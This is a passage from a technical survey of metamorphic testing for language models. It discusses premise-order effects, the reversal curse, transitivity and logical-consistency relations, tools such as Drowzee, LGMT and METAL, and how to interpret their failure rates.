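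Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 30 sample exams that the International Software Testing Qualifications Board publishes for human testers. Only GPT-5 (August 2025 version) and Gemini 3 Flash reached the 65% pass mark on all 30. But the exams and their answers are online, so the models might have memorised them.

To check, Ul Haq and Cabot took about 87 questions that each model had answered correctly, spread over the exams and levels of difficulty, and altered each in six ways. A certified tester confirmed that the alterations preserved the meaning of the questions. The table shows how many errors each alteration caused:

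| Alteration | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| Add one neutral sentence | 4 | 7 |
| Add several neutral sentences | 5 | 8 |
| Reorder the options | 4 | 5 |
| Add irrelevant options | 5 | 7 |
| Make every option irrelevant and add "none of the above" | 12 | 8 |

Reordering changed about 5% of GPT-5's answers and 6% of Gemini's. This is some evidence that the models had not merely memorised the answer letters, though a model that had memorised the text of the correct option would also pass. Some of the errors may be due to chance, especially for GPT-5, whose randomness users cannot turn off. The numbers are also too small to show which model handles reordering better.

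Testing only questions that the models have already answered correctly may make them look more consistent than they are. If position matters most when a model is unsure, this selection leaves out many of the cases where order would matter.

GPT-5 had the most trouble with the last alteration. It changes the correct answer to "none of the above", so a model that always picks the most plausible of the other options will fail.

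### Reordering premises

From "If A then B", "If B then C" and "A is true", it follows that C is true, whichever of the three comes first. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested whether four models respected this. (This is Xinyun Chen, not the T. Y. Chen who first proposed metamorphic testing.)

The logic problems used nonsense words. For example, a model might be told that Alice is feg and tess, given rules such as "If feg and tess, then rabe", and asked to prove that she is wozz. The conclusion was always true, and an answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid. The proofs needed from 4 to 12 rules, with 200 problems for each number of rules.

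In the *forward order*, the rules appear in the order in which the proof uses them. To measure how far another order departs from it, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau. For n rules, let C be the number of pairs in the same order as in the proof and D the number of reversed pairs. Then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

With three rules, the order 2, 1, 3 reverses one pair and keeps two, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The forward order has a τ of 1 and its exact reverse a τ of −1. These are the accuracies for proofs that needed 12 rules:

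| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best with the forward order. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, got steadily worse as the rules moved further from that order, but GPT-4-turbo did better with the rules fully reversed than slightly shuffled. A tester who tried only one new order could therefore underestimate the effect. Adding rules that the proof did not need increased the effect.

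Many of the failed proofs contained invented facts. The models tended to apply the rules in the order given, and if a rule's conditions were not yet met, they sometimes asserted the missing fact. PaLM 2-L did so in 8.5% of problems with the rules in forward order and 30.0% with the order reversed.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences within 220 school mathematics problems, keeping the final question in place. They excluded problems in which any new order would change the answer. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. Random reordering would probably reduce accuracy less, because Chen and colleagues sometimes searched for an order that made a model fail and based the new version on it.

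In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He ends up with 240 of them. The altered version mentions the loss last but still says that it happened on the way home. All four models got this version wrong, and the answer that Chen and colleagues print subtracts the 10 bills at the end to reach 290. The altered problem is still solvable, but the order is awkward, and a hurried person might make the same mistake.

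### Order changes that should alter the answer

Some changes of order are supposed to change the meaning. MR-132 swaps "before" and "after" in a yes-or-no question and requires a different answer. The answer to "Did the First World War end before the Second began?" should be "yes", and the answer to the version with "after" should be "no". The relation does not hold for events that happened at the same time, since "no" is then correct for both questions. If the tester also swaps the two events, the answer should stay the same, because "Did the Second World War begin after the First ended?" means the same as the original question.

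MR-36, a relation for dialogue systems, changes the order of actions and requires a different output. "Save the file, then close the program" and "Close the program, then save the file" should not produce the same plan. But swapping the actions in "Buy milk and post the letter" may not matter, so a system could reasonably respond to both versions in the same way. Where the order matters, a stricter test would require the same steps in the new order.

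In sentiment analysis, MR-159 swaps the two things in a comparison. This turns "This phone is better than my old one", which praises the new phone, into "My old phone is better than this one", which is a complaint about it. But "The soup was even better than the steak" praises the meal in either order.

### Swapping the two sides of a relation

In relation extraction, a system reads a text and states how two people or things in it are related. A tester can keep the text the same and swap the order of the pair in the question. MR-141 requires an equivalent answer when the relation is symmetrical, such as "married to", while MR-142 requires the inverse when it is asymmetrical, so "parent of" should become "child of".

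Both are cases of one rule. Every relation R has an inverse $R^{-1}$, which holds from b to a whenever R holds from a to b. If f(a, b) is the relation that the system reports from a to b, then

$$f(b, a) = f(a, b)^{-1}$$

A symmetrical relation is its own inverse.

The tester needs to know which kind of relation a pair has, which can depend on the exact word. "Sibling" is symmetric but "sister" is not, because if Anna is Ben's sister, Ben is Anna's brother. A comparator also needs a list of inverses to check MR-142 properly.

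Cho and colleagues report a failure rate of 6% for MR-141, against 80% for MR-142. But when they sort the same MR-141 test groups by whether the first answer matched its label, the violations add up to 49%. The 6% and 49% figures conflict, so neither reliably shows how often models treat a symmetrical relation inconsistently.

### The reversal curse

In a related test, the model must recall a fact from memory instead of reading it in a supplied text. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the title of their paper, *The Reversal Curse*, as the name for the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A".

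"The Reversal Curse" reports fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but the description always came before the name. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. A second set of facts put the name first, and accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in the other. After training on that set, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Larger models, more facts and training examples that stated other facts in both orders did not help.

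For real people, they asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it did so 79% of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs and asked GPT-4 to name the parent's child. It named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This second experiment is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts were in GPT-4's training data or in which order each was stated. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions about private individuals, although Llama models that had not been trained to decline questions showed the same pattern.

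Swapping the two sides of a relation counts as a metamorphic relation only under the wider definition, because the tester builds the second question from the first answer. The test works best for facts that pair one thing with exactly one other. With other facts, a system can fail the test even though both its answers are correct, for example if it names Charles as Prince William's father and then answers "Harry" when asked for a son of Charles.

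The reversal curse applies to what a model has learned in training. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" in the prompt, models could infer "B is A". The curse therefore doesn't explain a failure of MR-142 on a text given to the system as input.

Later work traced part of the cause to training. Most models learn to predict the next word from the words before it, so text that puts a description before a name gives them no practice at going from the name to the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns this way, with GLM, which learns to fill gaps in a text. On a reversed task, GLM answered correctly about 80% of the time and Llama never did. A modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

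Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that more data alone will not solve the problem. A few facts appear often, but most are rare, so even trillions of words will contain many facts in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. For example, "Daphne Barrington directed the film" would also appear as "film the directed Daphne Barrington". Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same amount of computing.

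## Relations over several inputs: transitivity, composition and logical consistency

Nearly all the relations described so far alter a single source input. A tester can also start from two or more source inputs and check whether the system's answers are consistent with each other. For example, if a system accepts that a poodle is a kind of dog and that a dog is a kind of animal, it should also accept that a poodle is a kind of animal.

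The definition of a metamorphic relation that Zheng and colleagues use allows any number of source inputs, but researchers rarely used more than one. In *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier relations for language systems and found that they shared a structure with a single source input. They proposed three classes of relations that use more than one.

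### Pairs that should keep their order

The first class is *pairwise systematicity*. The tester compares the outputs for two source inputs, applies the same transformation to both, and compares the new outputs. In sentiment analysis, if s is the score and t is a piece of text to add, the relation is

$$s(x_1) > s(x_2) \Rightarrow s(x_1 + t) > s(x_2 + t)$$

Suppose a system gives "A wonderful film" a score of 0.9 and "A decent film" a score of 0.6. The tester puts "I watched this movie with my brother" in front of both. Both scores may change, but the first should still be higher. The tester doesn't need to know whether the added sentence is positive or negative, as an ordinary directional relation would require. The catalogue lists this relation as MR-145.

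Pairing inputs produces a very large number of tests. With n source inputs there are n² ordered pairs, so the 10,605 film reviews that Manino and colleagues used gave more than 112 million, or about 56 million if each pair is counted in only one direction. These tests need only 21,210 runs of the system, because it scores each review once with the added text and once without. A relation over three inputs has on the order of n³ tests, so 1,000 words would give about a billion ordered triples.

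However, these tests are not independent. One review with an unstable score can cause violations in thousands of pairs, so many violations may come from a few faults.

Manino and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa trained for sentiment analysis and found few violations:

| Added text | Position | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| My friends were happy, though. | End | 10.0% |
| Anyway, the sound of the rain outside was soothing. | End | 9.0% |
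| As always: popcorn and coke make everything better! | End | 7.8% |
| Thank you. | Start | 6.8% |
| I watched this movie with my brother. | Start | 5.7% |
| Here is my review: | Start | 4.5% |

Some of these violations may be harmless. The relation has no margin for near ties, so a tiny change in score can reverse the order of two reviews that score 0.981 and 0.980. The sentence with the highest failure rate is also a poor choice, because "though" makes sense after a complaint but sounds odd after praise.

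The review that appeared in the most violations was "This isn't a 'Friday' worth waiting for", which the model had wrongly labelled positive. Violations occurred in 26.9% of its tests. The model also wrongly labelled as positive a review that called a comedy a "wretched work", but that review caused no violations. A model can be badly wrong about a review and still keep it in the same place relative to the others, so Manino and colleagues recommend using these tests alongside labelled ones.

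### Looking inside the model

The second class, *pairwise compositionality*, tests whether a model builds its answer from the right parts. It compares two inputs at two stages: in the numbers that the model computes internally, and in the final output. If z₁ and z₂ are the internal numbers and y₁ and y₂ the outputs, the relation has the form

$$P_{hid}(z_1, z_2) \Rightarrow P_{out}(y_1, y_2)$$

Their example comes from natural language inference. "There was no tree" entails "There was no pine", but "There was no gun" does not entail "There was no woman". To get both right, a model has to treat "tree" as more general than "pine", but not "gun" as more general than "woman".

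Manino and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to predict whether the first word in a pair is more general than the second. It was right 98.8% of the time, so those numbers contain this information. If the probe's score is higher for "tree" and "pine" than for "gun" and "woman", the model's entailment score should be higher too. In other contexts the more specific word has to come first, as when "Some roses bloom in spring" entails "Some flowers bloom in spring".

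They combined 292 pairs of words with 211 contexts to make about 9 million tests, and ran them on a version of RoBERTa trained for inference. The model violated the relation in 40.6% of the tests, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. They conclude that the model does not behave compositionally.

That conclusion is too strong, because a perfect model would also violate this relation often. "There was no tree" entails "There was no pine", and "There was no fruit" entails "There was no apple". A good model gives both a score close to 1, and logic doesn't determine which should be slightly higher. The same applies to the probe's two scores. The difference between contexts is better evidence of a weakness. The failure rate was 31.2% where the specific word has to come first and 51.9% in contexts like "There was no", which earlier studies with labelled data had also found difficult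 for models.

### Chains of three

The third class is *three-way transitivity*. If v(a, b) means that the system says a relation holds from a to b, then

$$v(x_1, x_2) \land v(x_2, x_3) \Rightarrow v(x_1, x_3)$$

The poodle, dog and animal at the start of this section are an example. The catalogue lists the relation as MR-54. Manino and colleagues applied it to a multilingual model that judges whether two words are synonyms, or whether one is a more general term for the other. They drew random triples from a list of words and kept those in which the model accepted the first two links. It then usually rejected the third:

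| Language | Failure rate, synonyms | Failure rate, general terms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.9% | 72.3% |
| German | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Chinese | 61.0% | 60.6% |
| Italian | 65.9% | 74.1% |

These rates show that the model's answers are inconsistent, but the third answer is not necessarily the wrong one. Most random words are unrelated, so many of the chains were probably included in the test because the model had wrongly accepted one of the first two pairs. If it says that "poodle" and "teapot" are synonyms, and that "teapot" and "kettle" are too, it is right to deny that "poodle" and "kettle" are synonyms.

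Synonymy is not strictly transitive, because a word can have several senses. "Difficult" can mean "hard", and "hard" can mean "solid", but "difficult" never means "solid".

A model could pass by rejecting every pair of words, because no triple would then satisfy the first half of the relation and there would be nothing to test.

### Joining premises and chaining implications

The catalogue contains four relations of this kind for natural language inference. Cho and colleagues ran each on 3,013 test groups. The examples here are invented.

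| Relation | Example | Required answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-77, join two premises that each imply the hypothesis | Premise: "Anna is playing the flute and Ben is playing the drums". Hypothesis: "Someone is making music" | Entailment, as before | 2% |
| MR-78, join two hypotheses that the premise implies | Premise: "Anna is playing the flute". Hypothesis: "Anna is making music and Anna is awake" | Entailment, as before | 1% |
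| MR-79, if x₁ implies x₂ and x₂ implies x₃, compare x₁ with x₃ | "Anna is playing the flute" implies "Anna is making music", which implies "Anna is making a sound" | Anything except contradiction | 0% |
| MR-80, if x₁ implies both x₂ and x₃, compare x₂ with x₃ | "Anna is playing the flute in the park" implies "Anna is making music" and "Anna is outdoors" | Anything except contradiction | 0% |

The failure rates are far below the study's overall average of 18%. For MR-79 and MR-80, one reason is that the output relation is permissive. Like a difference relation, it accepts two of the three labels, and a system that always answered "neutral" to the final pair would never fail. In the MR-79 example, the test would accept "neutral" even though it is wrong, since anyone playing the flute is making a sound. MR-77 and MR-78 have a strict requirement but also produced few violations, which suggests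 that joined sentences were easy for the models.

A stricter version of MR-80 would be incorrect. In the example of Anna in the park, "neutral" is the right answer because making music does not imply being outdoors, but in other cases one statement does imply the other. Logic guarantees only that two statements cannot contradict each other if both follow from the same possible situation. MR-167, a relation for detecting whether two texts agree, has the same condition but requires x₂ to imply x₃. If "imply" has its usual meaning, this requirement would cause a false alarm in the Anna example.

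For MR-79, strict logic would require "entailment". But people who label inference data often accept a hypothesis that is very likely rather than certain, and the uncertainty can add up along a chain. "Anna has put up her umbrella" suggests that it is raining, and rain suggests that the ground is wet. But Anna may be using the umbrella against the sun, so a careful reader might label the first and last statements "neutral". A permissive relation that also accepts "neutral" avoids this false alarm but can miss real errors.

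Two relations for fake news detection treat a text as a conjunction, which is false exactly when at least one of its parts is false. MR-53 joins two texts, at least one of which is false, and requires the system to call the combination false. MR-52 splits a false text into parts and requires the system to call at least one of them false. MR-52 does not hold for texts that mislead by combining true statements. For example, "The minister visited the factory on Monday. It burned down on Tuesday" may contain two true sentences and still give a false impression.

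### Combining people, places and texts

Two metamorphic relations for relation extraction involve three people or things. MR-144 applies when x₁ has an asymmetrical relation to x₂ and x₂ has a symmetrical relation to x₃, and it requires x₁ to have the same asymmetrical relation to x₃. For example, if Maria is Anna's mother and Anna and Ben are siblings, Maria should also be Ben's mother. MR-143 is similar but replaces the first member of the asymmetrical relation instead of the second. If Anna is Maria's child and Anna and Ben are siblings, Ben should also be Maria's child.

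Both fail for half-siblings and for many other symmetrical relations. If Maria is Anna's mother and Anna is married to Tom, Maria is not Tom's mother. The tester therefore needs a list of the pairs of relations that combine in this way, not just a list of the symmetrical ones.

In named entity recognition, a system finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The catalogue has several relations in which the tester joins two texts, and the system should find exactly the names that it found in each text separately:

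$$f(x_1 + x_2) = f(x_1) \cup f(x_2)$$

For example, if a system finds "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw" in one sentence and "Einstein" and "Princeton" in another, it should find exactly those four names when the sentences are joined. This output relation is much stricter than "anything except contradiction", because a single missing or extra name violates it.

A composition relation can be too strict if one text changes how a reader understands the other. In "Jordan is lovely in spring", "Jordan" is probably the country. If the next sentence is "She always plants tulips", Jordan is probably a person.

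In other relations, the tester removes a sentence and the system should find the original names minus those in the removed sentence. This subtraction gives the wrong expected result when a removed name also appears in the remaining text. If two sentences mention Warsaw and the tester removes one, the system should still find Warsaw.

### Drowzee: deriving new facts from old ones

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, use logic to generate questions that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. (They are not the team that studied position bias.) Their tool works in four steps:

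1. Collect facts from sources such as Wikipedia. Each fact is a *triple* of two things and the relation between them, such as (Kyoto, located in, Japan).
2. Derive new facts with rules of logic.
3. Turn each new fact into a yes-or-no question, using templates such as "Is it true that ...?". The model must answer and then list the facts it relied on.
4. Compare the structure of the listed facts with that of the known ones.

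The second step uses five rules:

| Rule | Known facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Kyoto is located in Japan | "Kyoto is not located in Japan" is false |
| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is different from Haruki Uemura | Haruki Uemura is different from Haruki Murakami |
| Inverse | Richard Brautigan influenced Murakami | Murakami was influenced by Brautigan |
| Transitivity | Kyoto is located in Japan, and Japan in Asia | Kyoto is located in Asia |
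| Composition | Lists of the awards that Murakami and Bob Dylan have won | Whether the two have an award in common |

Not every rule suits every relation. Li and colleagues print a triple in which the asteroid 4769 Castalia follows 4768 Hartley. "Follows" here means "comes directly after", so applying transitivity to this relation would produce false facts.

For the fourth step, the tool draws two graphs, one from the facts in the model's answer and one from the known facts. The things are the points of each graph and the relations are the lines between them. It compares the points with one another, and separately the lines, using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of different items in both together:

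$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the points are too dissimilar, the tool reports false knowledge. If the lines are too dissimilar, it reports faulty inference.

Suppose the question is whether Kyoto is in Asia. The known facts contain the points Kyoto, Japan and Asia. A model answers "yes" because Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in East Asia. The relations match, so the lines have a similarity of 1. But the sets of points share only two of four distinct points, Kyoto and Japan, so their similarity is 0.5. With a threshold above 0.5, the tool would report false knowledge in a correct answer. Further true facts about Kyoto would lower the similarity more.

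Li and colleagues tested six models on nine subject areas and reported hallucination rates between 24.7% and 59.8%. They attribute the largest share of the hallucinations to poor logical reasoning. Their tool counts a refusal to answer as correct, so a model that often refuses could score well while giving few correct answers.

The Drowzee paper calls its method metamorphic testing, but under the usual definition it is closer to testing against labels. Drowzee derives the right answer to each question from collected facts and checks each response separately. A metamorphic version would ask the model whether Kyoto is in Japan, whether Japan is in Asia, and whether Kyoto is in Asia, and report a violation if the model answered yes to the first two and no to the third. That test would need no collected facts, but it would miss a model that was consistently wrong. Drowzee can catch such a model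 if its collected facts are right.

### Questions about time

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends Drowzee by adding facts with dates. It uses *metric temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about when events happen. For example, $\mathcal{F}_{[1,3]}(E)$ means that event E happens at some point between one and three years from now.

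Their example is the television series *Ben 10*, whose original run lasted from 2005 to 2008. For which years t is it true that the series was on air at some point between t + 1 and t + 3? The period must end no earlier than 2005 and begin no later than 2008:

$$t + 3 \ge 2005 \quad \text{and} \quad t + 1 \le 2008$$

So t can be any year from 2002 to 2007. The year 2000 is not among them, so the answer to whether the series aired one to three years after 2000 is "no". Claude 3.5 answered "yes". It gave the correct dates for the series but placed them between 2001 and 2003. Since the tool computes the whole range of valid years, it can generate as many questions with the answer "yes" or "no" as the tester wants.

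The questions can be awkwardly worded. The question here was whether the series did "finally air" in the period, phrased that way because the operator $\mathcal{F}$ is called "finally". In ordinary English the phrase suggests a delay, or perhaps the last broadcast. The wording doesn't excuse Claude's answer here, but it might change the meaning of other questions.

Li and colleagues report hallucination rates across nine models of 16.7% to 39.2% on questions about time and 24.7% to 59.8% on the other questions. They also describe models as particularly prone to errors about time. The ranges alone do not support this, since rates are generally lower on the questions about time, but the two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

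### LGMT: relations from formal logic

Paraphrasing can accidentally change a text's meaning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, try to avoid this by altering a problem's logic first and then its wording. Each problem has several premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises. A test compares one source problem with one follow-up, but the premises taken together must imply the same things in both.

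The source problems come from three collections that supply each problem both in English and in *first-order logic*, a formal language with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there is". The tool applies a law of logic to the formulas, and a language model translates the result back into English. For example, the law of contraposition turns "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". (Neither is true of penguins, but the model only has to judge what follows.)

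Zhou and colleagues define 20 relations, all of which require the same answer. They generated 76,298 test groups and ran a sample of 3,091 on six models:

| What changes | Relations | Example | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | 3 | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
| Names and terms | 2 | Replace "is a social media application" with "has property P" throughout | 33.1% |
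| The form of a statement | 10 | "All A are B" becomes "Everything is either not A or is B" | 24.8% |
| The set of premises | 5 | Repeat a premise, or change the order | 16.3% |

The three collections include correct answers, so the results can also show what the metamorphic tests missed. Every test group has one of three outcomes:

| Model | Both answers right | Answers differ (violation) | Same wrong answer twice |
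|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| o4-mini | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |

The failure rate is a poor way to rank these models. DeepSeek Reasoner had the most violations but the third-highest share of test groups with two right answers, because it seldom gave the same wrong answer twice.

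The same problem affects comparisons of prompts. When Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek Reasoner to think step by step, its failure rate rose from 20.7% to 29.4%, even though the share of groups with two right answers also rose, from 49.9% to 56.7%. The share with the same wrong answer twice fell from 29.4% to 13.9%, as many consistent errors became inconsistent ones. Adding worked examples to the step-by-step prompt lowered the failure rate for five of the six models.

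Repeating a premise adds no information to a problem, but it changed the answer in 15.9% of cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, even though Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could. None of the 20 relations measures this chance variation by resubmitting an unchanged problem, as MR-49 does.

The changes to the conclusion have another weakness. Adding "or five times five equals one" to a false conclusion keeps it false only if the model may use arithmetic that the premises do not mention. A model that relied strictly on the premises could reasonably answer "unknown".

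### A failure that was correct

Zhou and colleagues print one violation in full to illustrate the effect of replacing terms, but the model's answers seem right both times. The premises of the source problem are that machine learning algorithms trained a text-summarising model, that all such algorithms are supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning, and that the last two can be ruled out. The conclusion is that supervised learning trained the model, and the tested system answered "true".

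In the follow-up, the first of these statements becomes a conditional statement that *if* anything trained the model, that thing was a machine learning algorithm. No premise establishes that anything did, but the conclusion is that a supervised algorithm trained the model. If nothing had trained it, all the premises could be true and the conclusion false, so the correct answer is "unknown". The system gave this answer and the right reason for it, that the premises do not guarantee that such an algorithm exists.

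The two versions differ because the formula did not capture everything in the original English sentence, and the laws of logic preserve only what the formula captured.

Zhou and colleagues report that only 1.4% of the violations they found were false alarms. They sampled 360 of the 4,613 violations and had GPT-5.4 check whether each follow-up problem matched its formula. People then checked the 54 that GPT-5.4 flagged and found four whose meaning had changed. One more false alarm came from misreading a model's output. The 1.4% is probably too low, because people did not check the follow-ups that GPT-5.4 had approved, and because the check compared each follow-up with its formula and not with the original English, so the printed example could pass it.

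### Probabilities that have to add up

If a system gives probabilities instead of labels, a tester can measure how inconsistent its answers are. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1:

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a bill will pass this year and, asked separately, 0.5 that it will not. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so at least one is wrong, but the tester cannot tell which. The right probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.4, in which case both answers are off by 0.1. In every case, the two errors add up to at least 0.2.

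The same figure can also represent a betting loss. If the model bought tickets at prices equal to its probabilities, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model would spend $1.20 to receive $1, losing 20 cents whether or not the bill passes.

With two source claims, the tester can also ask about their combination. If the probability of rain is 0.6 on Saturday and 0.7 on Sunday, the probability of rain on both days must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. It cannot be higher than 0.6, because rain on both days includes rain on Saturday. It cannot be lower than 0.3, because of the rule

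$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

An answer of 0.2 would make the probability of rain on at least one day 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is impossible. The range from 0.3 to 0.6 still allows many answers, but the tester can make the test stricter by also asking for the probability of rain on at least one day. The four answers must then satisfy the equation to within rounding error.

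Such checks are useful for forecasts, because nobody knows the right answer until the event has happened. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed them for tasks where people cannot easily judge a model's answers, including forecasting and evaluating chess positions. One of their checks uses the fact that a sports record can only improve, and they found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast records getting worse. In later work on language models as forecasters, Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it, as in the ticket example.

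A useless forecaster can still pass the first check every time, by giving every claim and every negation a probability of 0.5.

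## How the catalogues were assembled

Most papers on testing language systems propose a few relations for a single task. Researchers have built larger collections by filling in general templates, gathering relations from published papers, or asking a language model for suggestions. The totals are hard to compare because a single relation in one collection may be listed as two dozen in another.

### METAL: filling in templates

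Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, started from four aspects of a language model's quality:

- *Robustness* is the ability to respond appropriately to abnormal input, such as misspelt text.
- *Fairness* means that results do not vary much with the user's demographic group.
- *Non-determinism* is the tendency to give different outputs for the same input.
- *Efficiency* is the time that the model takes to respond.

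They left out security, privacy and explainability because a tester cannot judge these from the outputs alone. They also left out correctness, which ordinary accuracy tests already measure.

They then chose six common tasks. The model picks a label in three of them (sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and news classification) and writes text in the rest (question answering, summarisation and information retrieval, which here means listing the ten most relevant pieces of information in a passage). They tested fairness on only three tasks, because they thought that changing a news story's label from "business" to "social" for some users would do less harm than changing a text's label to "toxic".

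Five templates cover all these combinations. In the table, x is the source input, x′ is the follow-up input, and O is a set of outputs from several follow-ups or repeated runs. D measures the distance between two outputs, and α is the largest distance allowed.

| Template | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | $f(x') = f(x)$ | Swapping letters should not change the sentiment |
| Discrepancy | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ | Replacing words with antonyms should change the sentiment |
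| Set equivalence | $o = f(x)$ for every o in O | A text should get the same toxicity label whichever group the user belongs to |
| Distance | $D(f(x), f(x')) \le \alpha$ | Adding random words should leave the summary similar |
| Set distance | $D(f(x), o) \le \alpha$ for every o in O | Repeated summaries of one text should be similar |

A tester turns a template into a relation by adding a way of changing the input. Hyun and colleagues wrote 13 functions for this. Seven alter characters, including one that converts text to *leetspeak*, so that "apple" becomes "4ppl3". Three replace or add words, two remove or replace sentences, and one adds a sentence stating the user's gender, age group, race or orientation.

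From these 13 functions they obtained 273 relations:

- For robustness, they used 10 functions on each of the six tasks. They made each change in four ways, once with their own code and once with each of three language models, which gives 10 × 6 × 4 = 240 relations.
- For fairness, they used 21 descriptions of the user, such as one for each of three age groups, and counted each as a relation.
- For non-determinism and efficiency, they counted one relation per task, which adds 12.

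"Replace words with synonyms" can therefore count as up to 24 relations.

Templates make gaps easy to see because a tester can check whether every task has a relation for every quality. But a template fixes only the form of a relation, and someone still has to match each change to the input with the right requirement for the output. One of Hyun and colleagues' functions replaces sentences with dummy text such as "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet", and they classify it as changing the meaning. Yet they use it for summarisation and information retrieval, where their only robustness template requires the output to stay similar. If the dummy text replaced the main point of an article, a good summary would change and the test would wrongly report a fault.

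### Multiplying failures by the quality of the change

A tester with 273 relations needs to know which are worth running. Hyun and colleagues argue that ranking them by failure rate, which they call the *attack success rate*, would put the relations that damage the text most at the top. In one of their altered inputs, "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" became "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" A different answer to the second question is not evidence of a fault in the model.

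They therefore multiply the two quantities:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{quality of the change}$$

To find the quality, they compare the meaning of each altered text with that of the original. If c is the average similarity of their sentences, and the text goes from n sentences to n′, the quality is

$$q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \ge 0.98 \\ c \cdot n'/n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

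and they average q over all the texts. The first line deals with "changes" that left the text as it was.

Suppose shuffling letters makes a model fail 50% of the time but has a quality of 0.4, while replacing words with synonyms makes it fail 30% of the time and has a quality of 0.9. Shuffling scores 0.20 and synonym replacement scores 0.27, so synonym replacement ranks higher despite causing fewer failures.

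This formula suits changes that should preserve meaning, but it works less well for antonyms, where a high similarity may mean that the replacement changed too little. It also gives no credit to paraphrases whose similarity reaches 0.98, although a model that fails on such a close paraphrase has a clear fault.

Hyun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 on 900 texts. Leetspeak was the most effective change for toxicity detection, news classification and summarisation. Swapping and shuffling letters worked best for sentiment analysis, and word-level changes such as synonyms worked best for question answering. Llama 2 failed 99% of the robustness tests for summarisation. Cho and colleagues point out that the METAL team did not check violations by hand, so it is unclear how many of those failures were real faults.

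The effectiveness also depended on who made the changes. In this table each row is a model under test, and each column shows what altered the inputs:

| Model under test | Hand-written code | PaLM | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

PaLM and Llama 2 each produced their least effective tests when testing themselves. GPT-3.5 did not have this weakness, but its advantage over ordinary code was small.

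Two of the METAL team returned to the problem of choosing among relations in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025), which compared four search algorithms with random selection on two language models. The paper reports a few "silver bullet" relations that confused the models on several tasks.

### Searching the literature

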